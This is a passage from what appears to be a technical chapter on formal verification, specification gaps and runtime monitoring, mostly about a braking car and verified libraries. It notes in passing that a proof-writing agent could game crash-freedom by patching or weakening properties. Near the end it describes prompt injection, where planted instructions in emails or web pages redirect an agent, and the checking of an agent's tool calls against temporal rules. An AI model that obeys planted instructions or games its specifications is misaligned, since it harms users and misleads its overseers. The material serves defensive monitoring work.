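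Contradictory assumptions do more damage because they make every property provable. For example, one engineer might assume that the car never exceeds 20 m/s, while another adds a minimum motorway speed of 60, meaning km/h, to a model that uses m/s. No trace satisfies both assumptions, so the tool can prove both that the car never hits an obstacle and that it always does.

The consistency check searches for a trace that satisfies all the assumptions. If none exists, many tools can return a small set of conflicting assumptions, in this case the two speeds. Contradictory guarantees are easier to notice because no system can meet them, so the proof fails.

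### Finding gaps by changing the program

A specification can be consistent and have plenty of witnesses but still permit bad behaviour. Mutation testing looks for such gaps. Engineers make small deliberate changes to a program and check whether each changed version, or mutant, still satisfies the specification. Here are four mutants of a controller that normally starts braking 0.3 seconds after a report and keeps braking until the car stops:

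| Mutant | Satisfies the property? | What the property lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Starts braking after 0.8 s | No | Nothing |
| Starts braking after 0.2 s | Yes | Nothing |
| Brakes all the time | Yes | A ban on braking without a report |
| Brakes for only 0.1 s in every 0.5 s | Yes | A duty to keep braking until the car stops |

The last mutant is dangerous. It satisfies the property even if the network keeps reporting the obstacle, because the car always brakes at some point within the next half-second. But the car decelerates at only about 1.6 m/s² on average, so it hits an obstacle 35 metres ahead at about 17 m/s (61 km/h).

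Someone has to judge whether each surviving mutant is harmful. The one that brakes slightly earlier is harmless, and a specification that ruled it out would be too strict. Mutation testing also finds only the gaps that the chosen changes expose.

### Proofs about a model of the code

Engineers often prove a property of a simplified model of a program, built before or after the program itself. Suppose the controller in the model reads each camera report immediately, but in the real code reports wait in a queue. The camera sends ten reports a second and the controller reads only eight. After ten seconds, 20 reports are waiting, and a new one waits 2.5 seconds to be read. At 20 m/s, the car travels 50 metres during that delay, which the model leaves out.

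Trace validation can catch this by checking a log of the running program against the model, just as engineers check an environment model against recorded drives. This log has a report at 10 seconds and braking at 12.5 seconds, which the model doesn't allow. A log of only the first second would have passed, because the delay at that point is still about a quarter of a second.

The developers of the Monad blockchain ran into this problem with a feature called reserve balance. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* uses this feature to show that a proof can catch flaws in a design but can miss bugs where the implementation diverges from the proved model.

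Sometimes nobody makes the comparison at all. Symbolic Software (2026) examined a formally specified implementation of ML-KEM, a standard for quantum-resistant encryption, by the company Cryspen. The specification had contained an error in its treatment of decompression since its first version in August 2024. The code didn't match it, but Cryspen had put the relevant module on a list of modules whose proofs the tool admits, which means that it accepts them without checking. A status file nevertheless marked the module as verified. (The two companies are in a public dispute, and this is the critic's account.)

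A formal model that doesn't quite match the code can still be useful for finding bugs. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an engineer at Anthropic who had the language model Opus 5.5 formalise a software development kit and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. Engineers can confirm each bug in the real code, so it hardly matters how faithful the formal model was. But to conclude that no bugs remain, they would have to trust the formal model and the specification, both written by Opus 5.5.

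### Bugs in verified distributed systems

How often do such faults occur in systems that experts have verified carefully? Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for them in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They reviewed and tested three research systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each runs on several computers that have to stay consistent with one another when messages are late or lost. They found 16 bugs:

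| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified program to the network, the disk and its clients | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" found 16 bugs in three verified systems. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is good evidence that the proofs worked. But many of the bugs were serious. Some crashed servers, and others returned wrong results to clients. In Chapar, for example, a network that delivered a message twice could break the consistency that the proof was meant to guarantee. In IronFleet, a tool could report success when the prover had crashed.

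The bugs clustered at the boundary between verified and unverified parts, where the assumptions are, so they are easier to look for. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit for testing this boundary that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

Other gaps are deliberate. The seL4 kernel's developers have proved that it keeps information confidential, but only for channels in their formal model. The model omits timing channels, through which a program can learn a secret by measuring how long something takes, so developers have to deal with those by experiment. Because the seL4 developers state this exclusion, someone building a system on the kernel can plan for it.

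### Proofs for 123 libraries

In 2026, writing proofs became so much easier that choosing a specification became a practical problem for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries are ordinary code for tasks like compressing files and parsing text, not AI systems.

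Nobody wrote specifications for these libraries. Anthropic and Theorem used tests that already existed for fuzzing, a technique that runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. For each library, volunteers or developers had written a fuzz harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to some of the library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe how the pipeline turns a harness into a theorem:

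1. Compile the library and the harness into a single executable for RISC-V processors. The compiler adds checks that make the program crash if it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the language leaves undefined. "Never crashes" therefore also rules out silent memory errors.
2. Combine the executable with a formal model of the processor and of Linux processes. A program generates the theorem, which in essence states that the fuzz test always passes.
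3. Have a Claude agent write a proof that the proof assistant Rocq accepts.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline then generates a new theorem for the patched executable, and the agent proves that instead.

Each theorem covers every input smaller than 64 MB, every memory layout and every operating system response that the model allows. Some harnesses test for more than crashes, such as whether data matches the original after being compressed and decompressed, and their theorems cover those checks too.

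The agent proved such theorems for 239 entry points, each the starting function of one harness. A proof is typically about 600,000 lines long, and the proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*). The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs, including some that fuzzing is unlikely to find because they occur only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

Crash-freedom alone is a very incomplete specification, since a library that does nothing never crashes. An agent that can patch the library could exploit this. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

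### What the proofs trust

For the 239 theorems, Lim and colleagues list three parts of the trusted computing base, which the proofs rely on but don't establish:

- **The theorem statement**, including the harness. It has to express what people mean by "correct".
- **The machine and operating-system model.** Real processors and Linux have to behave as the model describes. The model covers only RISC-V programs that run in a single thread and contain all their libraries.
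- **The proof checker.** Rocq has to reject every invalid proof, which also depends on the compiler that built it and on the computer that runs it.

The proofs need essentially no review, however long they are. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026), a similar project by Google DeepMind, verified security properties of the Signal messaging protocol's reference implementation. Its roughly 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and processor model. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the trusted part in 130 hours, while reading the proofs would take 16 working years.

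Both projects verify compiled machine code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) gives this as a main reason for working on executables, along with being able to use one model for programs in many languages. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used. A proof about a RISC-V executable doesn't by itself cover the executable that an x86 server runs.

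Proofs about source code require trusting more unverified software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib, a compression library. The fuzzer found a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting software that Lean programs need to run. The proof didn't cover the runtime, so the overflow wasn't an error in the proof or the checker.

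Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that the part that must be trusted is still huge even for machine code, because somebody has to validate the models of the processor and of Linux. Keles also wants people to name the properties proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This seems sensible now that proofs are easy to produce. When a proof took years, people had a strong reason to choose a property worth proving, and other experts examined the result. Even then, a general label could hide gaps. Succinct Labs announced in October 2025 that it had worked with the Nethermind Security team to verify the correctness of all the core chips in its SP1 Hypercube virtual machine. Gunton later described the known limits of that work and further gaps that were discovered only afterwards.

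### One read or two

Pre-QED concerns the first item on the list, the theorem statement. For a library, the environment E is the client, whatever program calls its functions. A fuzz harness is one such client, and it usually makes a fixed series of calls. A proof that this client never crashes the library does not cover a client that calls the functions in another order.

Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that has functions to open a stream of bytes, read from it and close it. The library keeps track of its position in the stream. If a client asks for more bytes than are left, the read function should return only the remaining ones. Instead, it compares the request with the length of the whole stream:

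if requested > capacity, then requested = capacity

The correct limit is capacity − position. The harness opens the stream, requests 64 bytes once and closes it. The position is 0 at that point, so the wrong limit and the correct one are equal, and the theorem is true for every input. But a client that opens a 64-byte stream and reads 40 bytes twice runs past the end:

| Call | Position before | Bytes left | Bytes copied | Past the end |
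|---|---|---|---|---|
| First read | 0 | 64 | 40 | 0 |
| Second read | 40 | 24 | 40 | 16 |

Reading in chunks is a normal way to use such a library. The 16 extra bytes may belong to something else in memory, such as a password.

In the terms used for environment models, the harness is the opposite of an over-approximation, since it leaves out most of what real clients do. Letting the client make any calls in any order would be too loose, though. It could read from a stream it had already closed, and the resulting crash would be the client's fault. The specification therefore needs an assumption that separates legal clients from illegal ones. Part of it, for this library, is the formula

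(not read) until open ∧ always (close ⇒ next ((not read) until open))

where "p until q" means that p holds at every step before q first becomes true, or forever if q never does. In words, a client may not read before first opening a stream, or after closing one until it opens another. A second rule covers the order of opening and closing, and three more concern data, such as the rule that a client may not request more bytes than fit in its buffer.

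Lim and colleagues had language-model agents extract such rules from each library's code and documentation and build a verification harness. The harness treats its input as a list of instructions, in which one byte selects an operation and the next supplies its argument. It skips or repairs any step that would break a rule. A theorem that the harness never crashes is meant to cover every client that follows the rules. The theorem is false for the example library, so trying to prove it would expose the bug.

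The published example harness doesn't cover every legal client. It computes the length of each read as the remainder after dividing a byte by 64, which gives 0 to 63, so no read fills the 64-byte buffer. A single byte also sets the length of the stream, which limits streams to 255 bytes. And the harness allows only one open stream at a time, although Lim and colleagues mention clients with several open. The proof would miss a bug that appeared only in one of these omitted cases. These gaps don't weaken their point about fuzz harnesses, but they show how easily a broader specification can leave something out too.

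They built harnesses for 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs Anthropic and Theorem had released. They excluded one program because it isn't a library, and OpenSSL and Mbed TLS because each has more than 2,000 functions, too many for people to review the harness properly. The table shows four of the libraries and the overall result. Coverage is the share of a library's functions that appear in the harness.

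| Library | Fuzz harness | Verification harness | Temporal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| cJSON | 6.5% | 100% | 5 |
| bzip2 | 33.3% | 100% | 5 |
| zlib | 58.0% | 93.2% | 6 |
| Varnish | 0.7% | 71.7% | 20 |
| All 29 | 22.1% on average | 89.3% on average | 234 in total |

Coverage doesn't measure how many different ways a harness can combine the functions. Two of the fuzz harnesses already had 100% coverage but may allow only one order of calls.

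The 234 rules also need checking. Lim and colleagues used spot checks, a language model as a judge, and a light manual review against the documentation. If a rule is too loose, it lets in an illegal client, and somebody will probably investigate the resulting crash. A rule that is too strict excludes legal clients, which makes the proof easier, so the error may go unnoticed.

Nobody has yet proved the new theorems. Lim and colleagues released the harnesses as open challenges, and they expect the proofs to be harder than the existing ones. A fuzz harness starts from a fresh state and makes a few calls, which a prover can follow one by one, but a verification harness can make any number of calls, so the prover needs an invariant, a condition that every legal call preserves. For the example library, once the bug is fixed, the invariant must include the condition that the position never exceeds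 the capacity. Real libraries need far more complicated invariants about shared memory and internal state, and the agent has to prove them for machine code. Fuzzing with the harnesses has already found new bugs.

The criticism applies less to the 239 proofs than to what people may conclude from them. Each theorem is true of its harness, and finding hundreds of bugs was worthwhile despite what the theorems leave out. But someone who reads that a library is "verified" will probably assume that reading from it twice is safe, which the theorems don't establish.

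### Translating requirements into logic

If specifications are now scarce, language models might write those too. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL were semantically correct. PDDL is a language that describes a planning problem by its objects, starting state and goal.

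The lower figure matches the score that Zuo, Velez and colleagues reported for GPT-4o in *Planetarium*, a 2024 benchmark. GPT-4o's output was valid PDDL 96.1% of the time and described a solvable problem 94.4% of the time, so a syntax checker or a planner wouldn't detect most of the errors. For example, suppose the instruction is to put the red block on the blue one and leave everything else in place. A translation whose goal requires only that red is on blue is valid and solvable, but it lets a robot knock over the rest.

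GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. They also concern descriptions of simple planning problems, not safety requirements in temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main claims the lowest certainty rating because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark, is closer to software verification. According to *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a model must write a Lean specification that matches a hidden one, and then a program that provably satisfies it. The designers excluded specifications that allow vacuous solutions. All the methods they tried struggled to complete both steps.

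The 2026 projects suggest that models have become much better at this. An agent wrote the Lean specifications for Signal under human guidance, and Lim and colleagues did not have to rewrite any of their generated harnesses. But neither project checked its specifications against independently written ones, so they don't provide an error rate to compare with the 24.8% figure.

Zheng and colleagues want engineers to check every generated specification for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, links to the system's requirements and agreement with the system's observed behaviour. The first three checks are easy to automate, but a wrong translation can pass all three. A correct specification can also fail the check against observed behaviour if the system has a bug.

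Another option is to get two independent translations and use a tool to find a trace on which they differ. Take the instruction "keep the lane closed until the inspector arrives". One formula may require the inspector to arrive eventually, while the other allows the lane to stay closed forever. The tool would return a trace in which the lane stays closed and the inspector never arrives. A road manager who has never read a formula can say whether that should count as a violation. But if both translations contain the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it, and two copies of the same language model may well make the same mistake.

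### Whether specifying has become the bottleneck

Lim and colleagues write that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus agree, and say that modelling and choosing assumptions also remain difficult. Kleppmann had predicted such a change in December 2025. Some of these writers have an interest in the claim, since Tolmach and Klaus work for a verification company and Lim and colleagues were introducing a method for writing specifications.

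Specification becomes the bottleneck partly because proofs get faster, even if specifying gets no harder. Suppose a project needs one year of work to write a specification and 19 to prove that the system meets it, about the scale of the seL4 proof. If AI cuts the proof work by 95%, the proof takes just under a year, and the specification's share of the total rises from 5% to about half.

In ordinary software, agents have proved hundreds of theorems about real machine code, and the main criticism is that they proved the wrong theorems. But they succeeded partly because the theorems were narrow. The 29 verification harnesses are broader and remain unproved, so better specifications may make proving the bottleneck again, at least for a time.

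A failed proof is one of the best ways to discover that a specification is wrong. When an agent can attempt a proof overnight instead of over several years, engineers can try a stricter property, look at the counterexample and revise the property the next day. Faster proofs therefore reduce the work of writing a specification, provided that somebody examines the failures and doesn't let the agent weaken the property until it passes.

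The claim applies less well to learned components. A language model that writes good Rocq proofs can't prove that a camera network is robust if the network isn't. For the braking car's network, proving and specifying are both still unsolved, and easier proving has so far helped mainly with the conventional code around it.

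## Monitoring assumptions during operation

A proof about the braking car applies only while its assumptions hold, and an assumption such as a dry road can fail during operation. Engineers therefore add monitors, programs that check the running car and report when a property or an assumption fails, though a report helps only if the car still has time to respond.

### What to check, and how early

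Engineers can monitor the property itself, the assumptions behind the proof, or the fit between the model and what the sensors measure.

| Target | Check for the braking car | Earliest warning |
|---|---|---|
| Property | The car is not touching an obstacle while moving | At the collision |
| Assumption | The road is dry | When a sensor detects water, perhaps minutes before any obstacle appears |
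| Fit | During full braking, the speed falls by at least 0.8 m/s every tenth of a second | A tenth of a second after braking begins |

Monitoring the property is often enough for ordinary software, because a program can stop at the violation and pass an error to the surrounding code. For a car, detecting the violation is too late because a collision can't be undone. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) point out in *ModelPlex* that monitoring the invariant from the proof is also too late. For the braking car on a dry road, the invariant is that the gap is at least v²/16. Once the gap is smaller, full braking may no longer stop the car in time, so a monitor has to react while the invariant still holds.

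An assumption monitor checks only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. Comparing the model's predictions with the car's measured behavior can also detect problems that nobody listed, such as spilled oil. If the speed falls by only 0.4 m/s in a tenth of a second of full braking, the model is wrong about this road, whatever the reason. But the car gets this warning only once it brakes, when it may already need the grip that the model predicted.

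The monitor can have bugs too. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, note that a component usually receives its inputs through a library that may change their format. They therefore add a second proof before deployment that the monitor's alarms correspond to real violations of the assumption. If a library converted road grip from a percentage to a fraction, for example, a monitor that still raised an alarm below 50 would do so on every road.

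### Verdicts after a finite trace

At any moment, a monitor has only the beginning of a trace to work with. It can return one of three verdicts:

- true, if every possible continuation satisfies the property;
- false, if every possible continuation violates it;
- not yet known, if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

A property is monitorable if, after every finite trace, some continuation would still lead to "true" or "false".

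| Property | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? |
|---|---|---|
| The car never hits anything | No | Yes, at a collision |
| The car eventually arrives | Yes, on arrival | No |
| A program doesn't read a stream until it has opened one | Yes, when it opens one | Yes, if it reads first |
| Always eventually the camera passes its self-test | No | No |

No monitor can decide the last property. Any finite trace can continue with the camera passing every later test, which satisfies the property, or failing every later test, which violates it. The verdict therefore stays "not yet known" forever.

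The pedestrian crossing depended on an assumption of the same form, "always eventually not emergency". Even if emergency vehicles approached for a week without a break, a monitor couldn't report that the assumption had failed. Engineers can solve this by adding a deadline, such as "there is a break in every two minutes". This assumption is stronger, so the controller still works under it, and a monitor can report a violation after two minutes without a break.

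Even a monitorable property may be impractical to monitor. Zheng and colleagues point out that some verified properties depend on physical states the system can't observe, and that others take too long to evaluate at runtime.

### Deriving a monitor from a proof

Mitsch and Platzer's method, ModelPlex, derives the monitor from a model that engineers have already proved safe. Their main example is a water tank whose level x must stay between 0 and a maximum m. A controller chooses a flow f between −1 (draining) and 1 (filling), and it chooses again within ε seconds. The flow may never exceed (m − x)/ε, since a higher flow could overfill the tank before the controller's next choice.

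1. Engineers give a theorem prover the claim that one round of the model can lead from the previous reading to the current one.
2. The prover can't prove this claim in general, because it is true of some pairs of readings and false of others. It simplifies the claim as far as possible and solves the differential equation for the water level along the way.
3. The conditions that remain contain only arithmetic, and together they form the monitor.

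With a plus sign for the current reading and t⁺ for the time since the controller's last choice, the result is

−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ x⁺ ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

The monitor checks, for each pair of consecutive readings, that the controller chose a permitted flow, that the level changed as expected for that flow, and that the controller ran on time. If every pair passes, the real run is also a run of the model, so the safety proof covers it up to the latest reading. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the same method to apply proofs about the RSS driving rules to actual runs.

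This formula is a model monitor. ModelPlex can also produce a controller monitor, which checks each command before it takes effect, and a prediction monitor, which checks whether a disturbance of limited size could make the system unsafe before the next check. The prediction monitor needs a bound on how far reality can depart from the model, because an unlimited disturbance could make the system unsafe between checks.

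A simulation of the tank shows why it helps to have more than one monitor. The controller ran every two seconds, and the tank's maximum level was 1. At four seconds, the controller monitor rejected an excessive inflow, and a fallback drained the tank instead. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unmodelled inflow of 0.05 per second raised the level by 0.1 more than the model predicted. The controller monitor couldn't detect this because the command was permitted. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the disturbance was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank from overflowing.

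Readings from real sensors would almost never satisfy the exact equation for x⁺. Engineers therefore add the expected noise and disturbance to the model, prove the resulting model safe, and derive the monitor from it.

Mitsch and Platzer also derived controller monitors for larger systems. A monitor's size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in its formula, and evaluation time grows in proportion to that number.

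| System | Size | Time to derive |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 12 | 0.3 s |
| Cruise control | 78 | 3.3 s |
| Robot avoiding obstacles | 108 | 23.4 s |
| Speed limit control | 163 | 2.1 s |

Model monitors can be far larger. An earlier version of the tool produced one with 19,850 operators for speed limit control. Translating the monitor into machine code could also introduce errors. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tried the result on robot hardware. The main assumption left unproved about the robot's safety was that the physical model is accurate, which the monitors check as the robot moves.

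### Learning a monitor for a black box

ModelPlex needs equations for the system, and nobody has equations for how a neural network responds to camera images of a street. Seshia and colleagues propose computing the weakest assumptions that guarantee φ, an approach known as introspective environment modelling. If there is a human operator, they also want the assumptions to be easy to turn into an explanation of why the system can't guarantee safety. In 2020 they described the problem of turning assumptions into working monitors as "largely unsolved".

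Other researchers learn the assumptions from examples. *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020) first runs the system on random input signals and labels each signal good or bad according to whether the output satisfies the specification. An algorithm then searches for a temporal logic formula that separates the two groups, tests it on new signals, and revises it when it finds a counterexample. The learned formula may describe the good examples too narrowly and fail to generalise.

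Torfah, Xie and colleagues applied a similar loop to operational design domains (ODDs) in *Learning Monitorable Operational Design Domains for Assured Autonomy* (2022). They treat the system as a black box and learn a monitor from simulated runs. The monitor uses only quantities that the system can observe while running to predict whether the system is about to leave the conditions in which it is safe. With this method, developers discover the ODD as well as declare it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes how widely practice varies, from checking a vehicle's state and surroundings to checking the range and distribution of the data. It also notes a problem for all such monitors: developers often use machine learning precisely because they can't fully specify the operating domain.

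*Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026), a successor that Torfah co-wrote, estimates risk using a learned Markov model whose states the monitor can't observe directly and whose transition probabilities are intervals. Given the observations so far, the monitor computes the probability of a violation within a fixed number of steps, using the values in the intervals that make a violation most likely.

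For the braking car, suppose the share of wet roads is known only to be between 10% and 20%, and a slip sensor gives a signal in 50% of checks on wet roads and 5% on dry ones. After one signal, the probability that the road is wet is 53% if the true share is 10% and 71% if it is 20%, so a cautious monitor uses 71%.

Skurka and colleagues tested their monitors on models of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, two robots that must not collide, and the board game snakes and ladders. They compared the results with those of an ideal monitor that has the true probabilities. In a typical robot test, a model with a single estimate for each probability underestimated the risk for almost half of the traces, while the interval model almost always overestimated it. Two methods that learned directly from the data, without a model, were much less accurate.

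The interval monitor took 20 milliseconds per estimate on a model with 2,161 states, which is fast enough for ten checks a second. With 10,760 states, every method tested gave estimates far from the ideal ones, and with 21,520 states the experiment did not finish in 12 hours. The intervals are guaranteed to converge to the true probabilities only if the learner knows the right states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some variables in snakes and ladders, even the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. A road model without a variable for grip would have the same weakness.

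### Switching to a verified fallback

An alarm needs a response. In the Simplex arrangement, a capable but unverified controller runs the system as long as a monitor's conditions hold, and otherwise a simpler, verified controller takes over. The fallback may brake, hover or limit the speed. It doesn't have to do the whole job, which is why engineers can verify it. (A shield, by contrast, leaves the original controller in charge.)

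*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) states that in aircraft this arrangement requires stronger assurance for the monitor, the switch and the fallback than for the function they guard. It also requires a monitor that has trustworthy inputs and keeps working when the learned function fails. The braking car's monitor needs a radar or another independent sensor, because a monitor that gets its information from the camera network will miss every pedestrian the network misses.

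The switch also has to come in time. Call a state recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there, whatever the environment does within the assumptions. The monitor has to switch while the state is still recoverable, with an allowance for the time between checks and the time the fallback needs to take effect. For the braking car, let the fallback be full braking with a delay of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of b. A state with gap g and speed v is then recoverable if

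g ≥ 0.5·v + v² / (2b)

The right-hand side is the car's stopping distance, which is 60 metres at 20 m/s on a wet road (b = 4 m/s²). The network reports obstacles at only 35 metres, when the state is already unrecoverable, so even a perfect monitor that switches at once can't prevent the collision. To stop in time, the car must be travelling at 14.8 m/s or less when an obstacle comes into range, so a monitor that detects a wet road has to slow the car before the network reports any obstacle.

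Slowing from 20 to 14.8 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 2.6 seconds and 45 metres, and the car may hit an obstacle that comes into range during that time. A safer design makes 14.8 m/s the default and allows 20 m/s only while the car has evidence that the road ahead is dry. If a rain sensor then fails in a way the car can detect, the trip takes longer but the car can still stop.

A human driver is a slow fallback. If a safety driver needs two seconds to take over, the car travels 40 metres before braking begins and another 25 metres while braking on a dry road. The total of 65 metres is nearly twice the camera's range. In Tempe, Uber's system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

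Mitsch and Platzer proved in a later paper that a fallback can recover from a bad command, because the monitor can discard the command before it has any physical effect. When the physical world deviates from the model, the corresponding theorem requires the fallback to act as soon as the deviation begins. A monitor that compares readings detects the deviation only afterwards, so the system needs a safety margin that covers the delay.

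The fallback also depends on assumptions. If the monitor has just detected weak brakes, the proof for emergency braking must not assume a deceleration of 8 m/s². Stopping in a motorway lane is safe only if the cars behind can stop too. Zheng and colleagues list several milder responses, including reduced autonomy, a restricted area of operation and a request for human help. A developer may need more than one fallback because none suits every violation.

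### Working from estimates

A monitor has access only to measurements, which can differ from the true values. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors whose error is at most Δ. The controller must be safe for every true value that a measurement allows, but the monitor checks only whether at least one possible true value explains the measurements.

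Comparing only consecutive measurements can miss a slow drift. Suppose that another aircraft flies at constant speed in the model, Δ is 0.1, and the readings are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.74.

| Reading | Possible true speeds | Possible given all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.40–0.60 |
| 0.62 | 0.52–0.72 | 0.52–0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64–0.84 | None |

Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so each consecutive pair passes, but no single speed is consistent with all three readings. A monitor that stores the range in the last column, which takes only two numbers, detects the drift at the third reading. Without this history, the possible drift over n steps grows to 2Δ(n + 1), and the controller would need a correspondingly larger safety margin.

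These results assume that the sensors work as specified. A speed sensor stuck at 0.50 agrees perfectly with a model of constant speed.

### Assumptions that no sensor can check

Some assumptions are about future events or hidden facts that the car can't observe, such as how hard the driver ahead will brake, whether someone is about to step out from behind a van, or whether an attacker has stolen a signing key. The monitor that Păsăreanu and colleagues built from a weakest assumption avoids this problem by using only TaxiNet's estimates.

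Developers can sometimes replace an assumption that the car can't check with one that it can. A car can't detect a child behind a van, but it can detect the van and slow down enough to stop for anyone who emerges. The proof then requires only a limit on how fast someone can emerge, instead of the assumption that nobody is there. Similarly, the car can leave a longer gap behind the driver ahead. Both precautions make every journey longer, whether or not the danger is real.

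Nothing on the car can detect the stolen key, so confidence in that assumption has to come from security work elsewhere. Developers should mark such assumptions as unmonitored, because otherwise a reader may take the absence of alarms as evidence that all the assumptions hold. Zou adds that the system must detect a change and also determine what it implies for safe operation. For example, knowing that visibility is 80 metres is useful only if someone has worked out how fast the car may drive in those conditions.

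### False alarms

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If each check has a one in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, the monitor will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour on average. Nine such monitors, one for each row in the earlier table of assumptions, would raise about 32 an hour. To average one false alarm per 1,000 hours, a single monitor would need a false alarm rate of about 3 in 100 million per check.

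Engineers can require two alarms in a row before the car reacts. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in a row would be one in 100 million, or about one false reaction in 2,800 hours. But false alarms, like missed pedestrians, often come in runs, so the real improvement may be much smaller. Waiting for the second alarm also delays the reaction by a tenth of a second, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres.

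Waiting longer before reacting leaves the car less distance in which to stop. At 20 m/s, a one-second delay like Uber's uses up 20 of the braking car's 35 metres. Reacting to everything is also dangerous, because a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind, and operators learn to ignore alarms that are nearly always false. If the assumption fails once in 100 hours, 3.6 false alarms an hour means 360 false alarms for every real one.

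It helps to match the response to the cost of being wrong. A weak sign of water on the road can justify slowing down by 5 m/s, which does little harm if the road is dry, while an emergency stop needs stronger evidence. Developers usually set these thresholds by testing, and Zheng and colleagues stress that a threshold calibrated in this way is not a formal guarantee. (Monitors can also enforce rules on the actions of software agents; see "Specifications for language-model agents".)

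### Revising the model and reopening the proof

Suppose a car brakes hard on a road that its sensors report as dry, but wet leaves limit its deceleration to 5 m/s². The environment model allowed no less than 8 m/s² on such roads, so the recorded trace shows that the model is wrong, even if nobody is hurt. The over-approximation argument then no longer applies to any car that relies on this model, including cars that have never driven on wet leaves.

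The developers first have to rule out a faulty sensor or a bug in the monitor. If the violation was real, they should change the environment model until it allows the recorded trace, then rerun the proof. With b = 5, the stopping distance from 20 m/s is 50 metres, so the proof fails for a camera with a range of 35 metres. The developers can limit the speed to 16.3 m/s, install a camera with a longer range, or exclude leaf-covered roads from the ODD, in which case the car has to recognise them. Until then, the whole fleet should drive more slowly. If the proof uses contracts, they have to replace the guarantee for the brakes and tyres and repeat the argument that combines the contracts, but the evidence for the camera network remains valid.

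Braking tests on leaves would give a better new bound than 5, because the first bad stop on record is unlikely to be the worst one possible. Mitsch and Platzer treat frequent violations as a sign that the model is inadequate, and a developer who only loosens the monitor until the alarms stop hides that sign.

Software can automate part of the revision. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* describes a process that computes new environment assumptions from violations at run time, adds them to the specification, and asks the user to resolve any conflict it can't. People should also review the successful revisions, because a new assumption can make the proof succeed again without making the system safer. For example, adding the assumption "there are no leaves on the road" doesn't make a car safer unless someone also keeps it off roads with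 leaves.

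## Specifications for language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and acts through tools, such as functions that send an email, query a database or pay a bill. An agent is easier to monitor than a self-driving car in one respect, because a tool call is a name with a list of arguments rather than an array of pixels. Software can also check a call against a rule before letting it run, but it is hard to know what the call will do.

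### Traces made of tool calls

For a language-model agent, the system S in S ∥ E ⊨ φ is the model together with the program that passes its calls to the tools. The environment E includes the tools and their effects, the data they read and change, the users, and any other text that reaches the model. Some of this text is untrusted. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or an email, for example, and the model may follow them.

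*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) checks only an agent's trace, which is the sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results. It puts no constraint on the language model's internal reasoning and, in effect, assumes that the model may propose any call at any time.

An agent's trace ends when the agent finishes, so φ is a rule over finite traces. "Always p" means p holds at every step up to the last one, and "eventually p" means p holds at some step before the trace ends. A checker can therefore enforce a liveness rule such as "eventually the agent logs out" by refusing the call that ends the session until the agent has logged out. *MENTOR* (2026) treats finishing as a tool call for this reason and supports rules about what must happen before it.

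### One rule and three traces

Suppose a company wants an agent never to send anything to an outside address after reading a confidential record. In temporal logic:

always (read_confidential ⇒ always not send_outside)

| Step | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Email a supplier | Read a confidential record |
| 2 | Read a confidential record | Look up the supplier's address |
| 3 | Email a colleague | Email the supplier |
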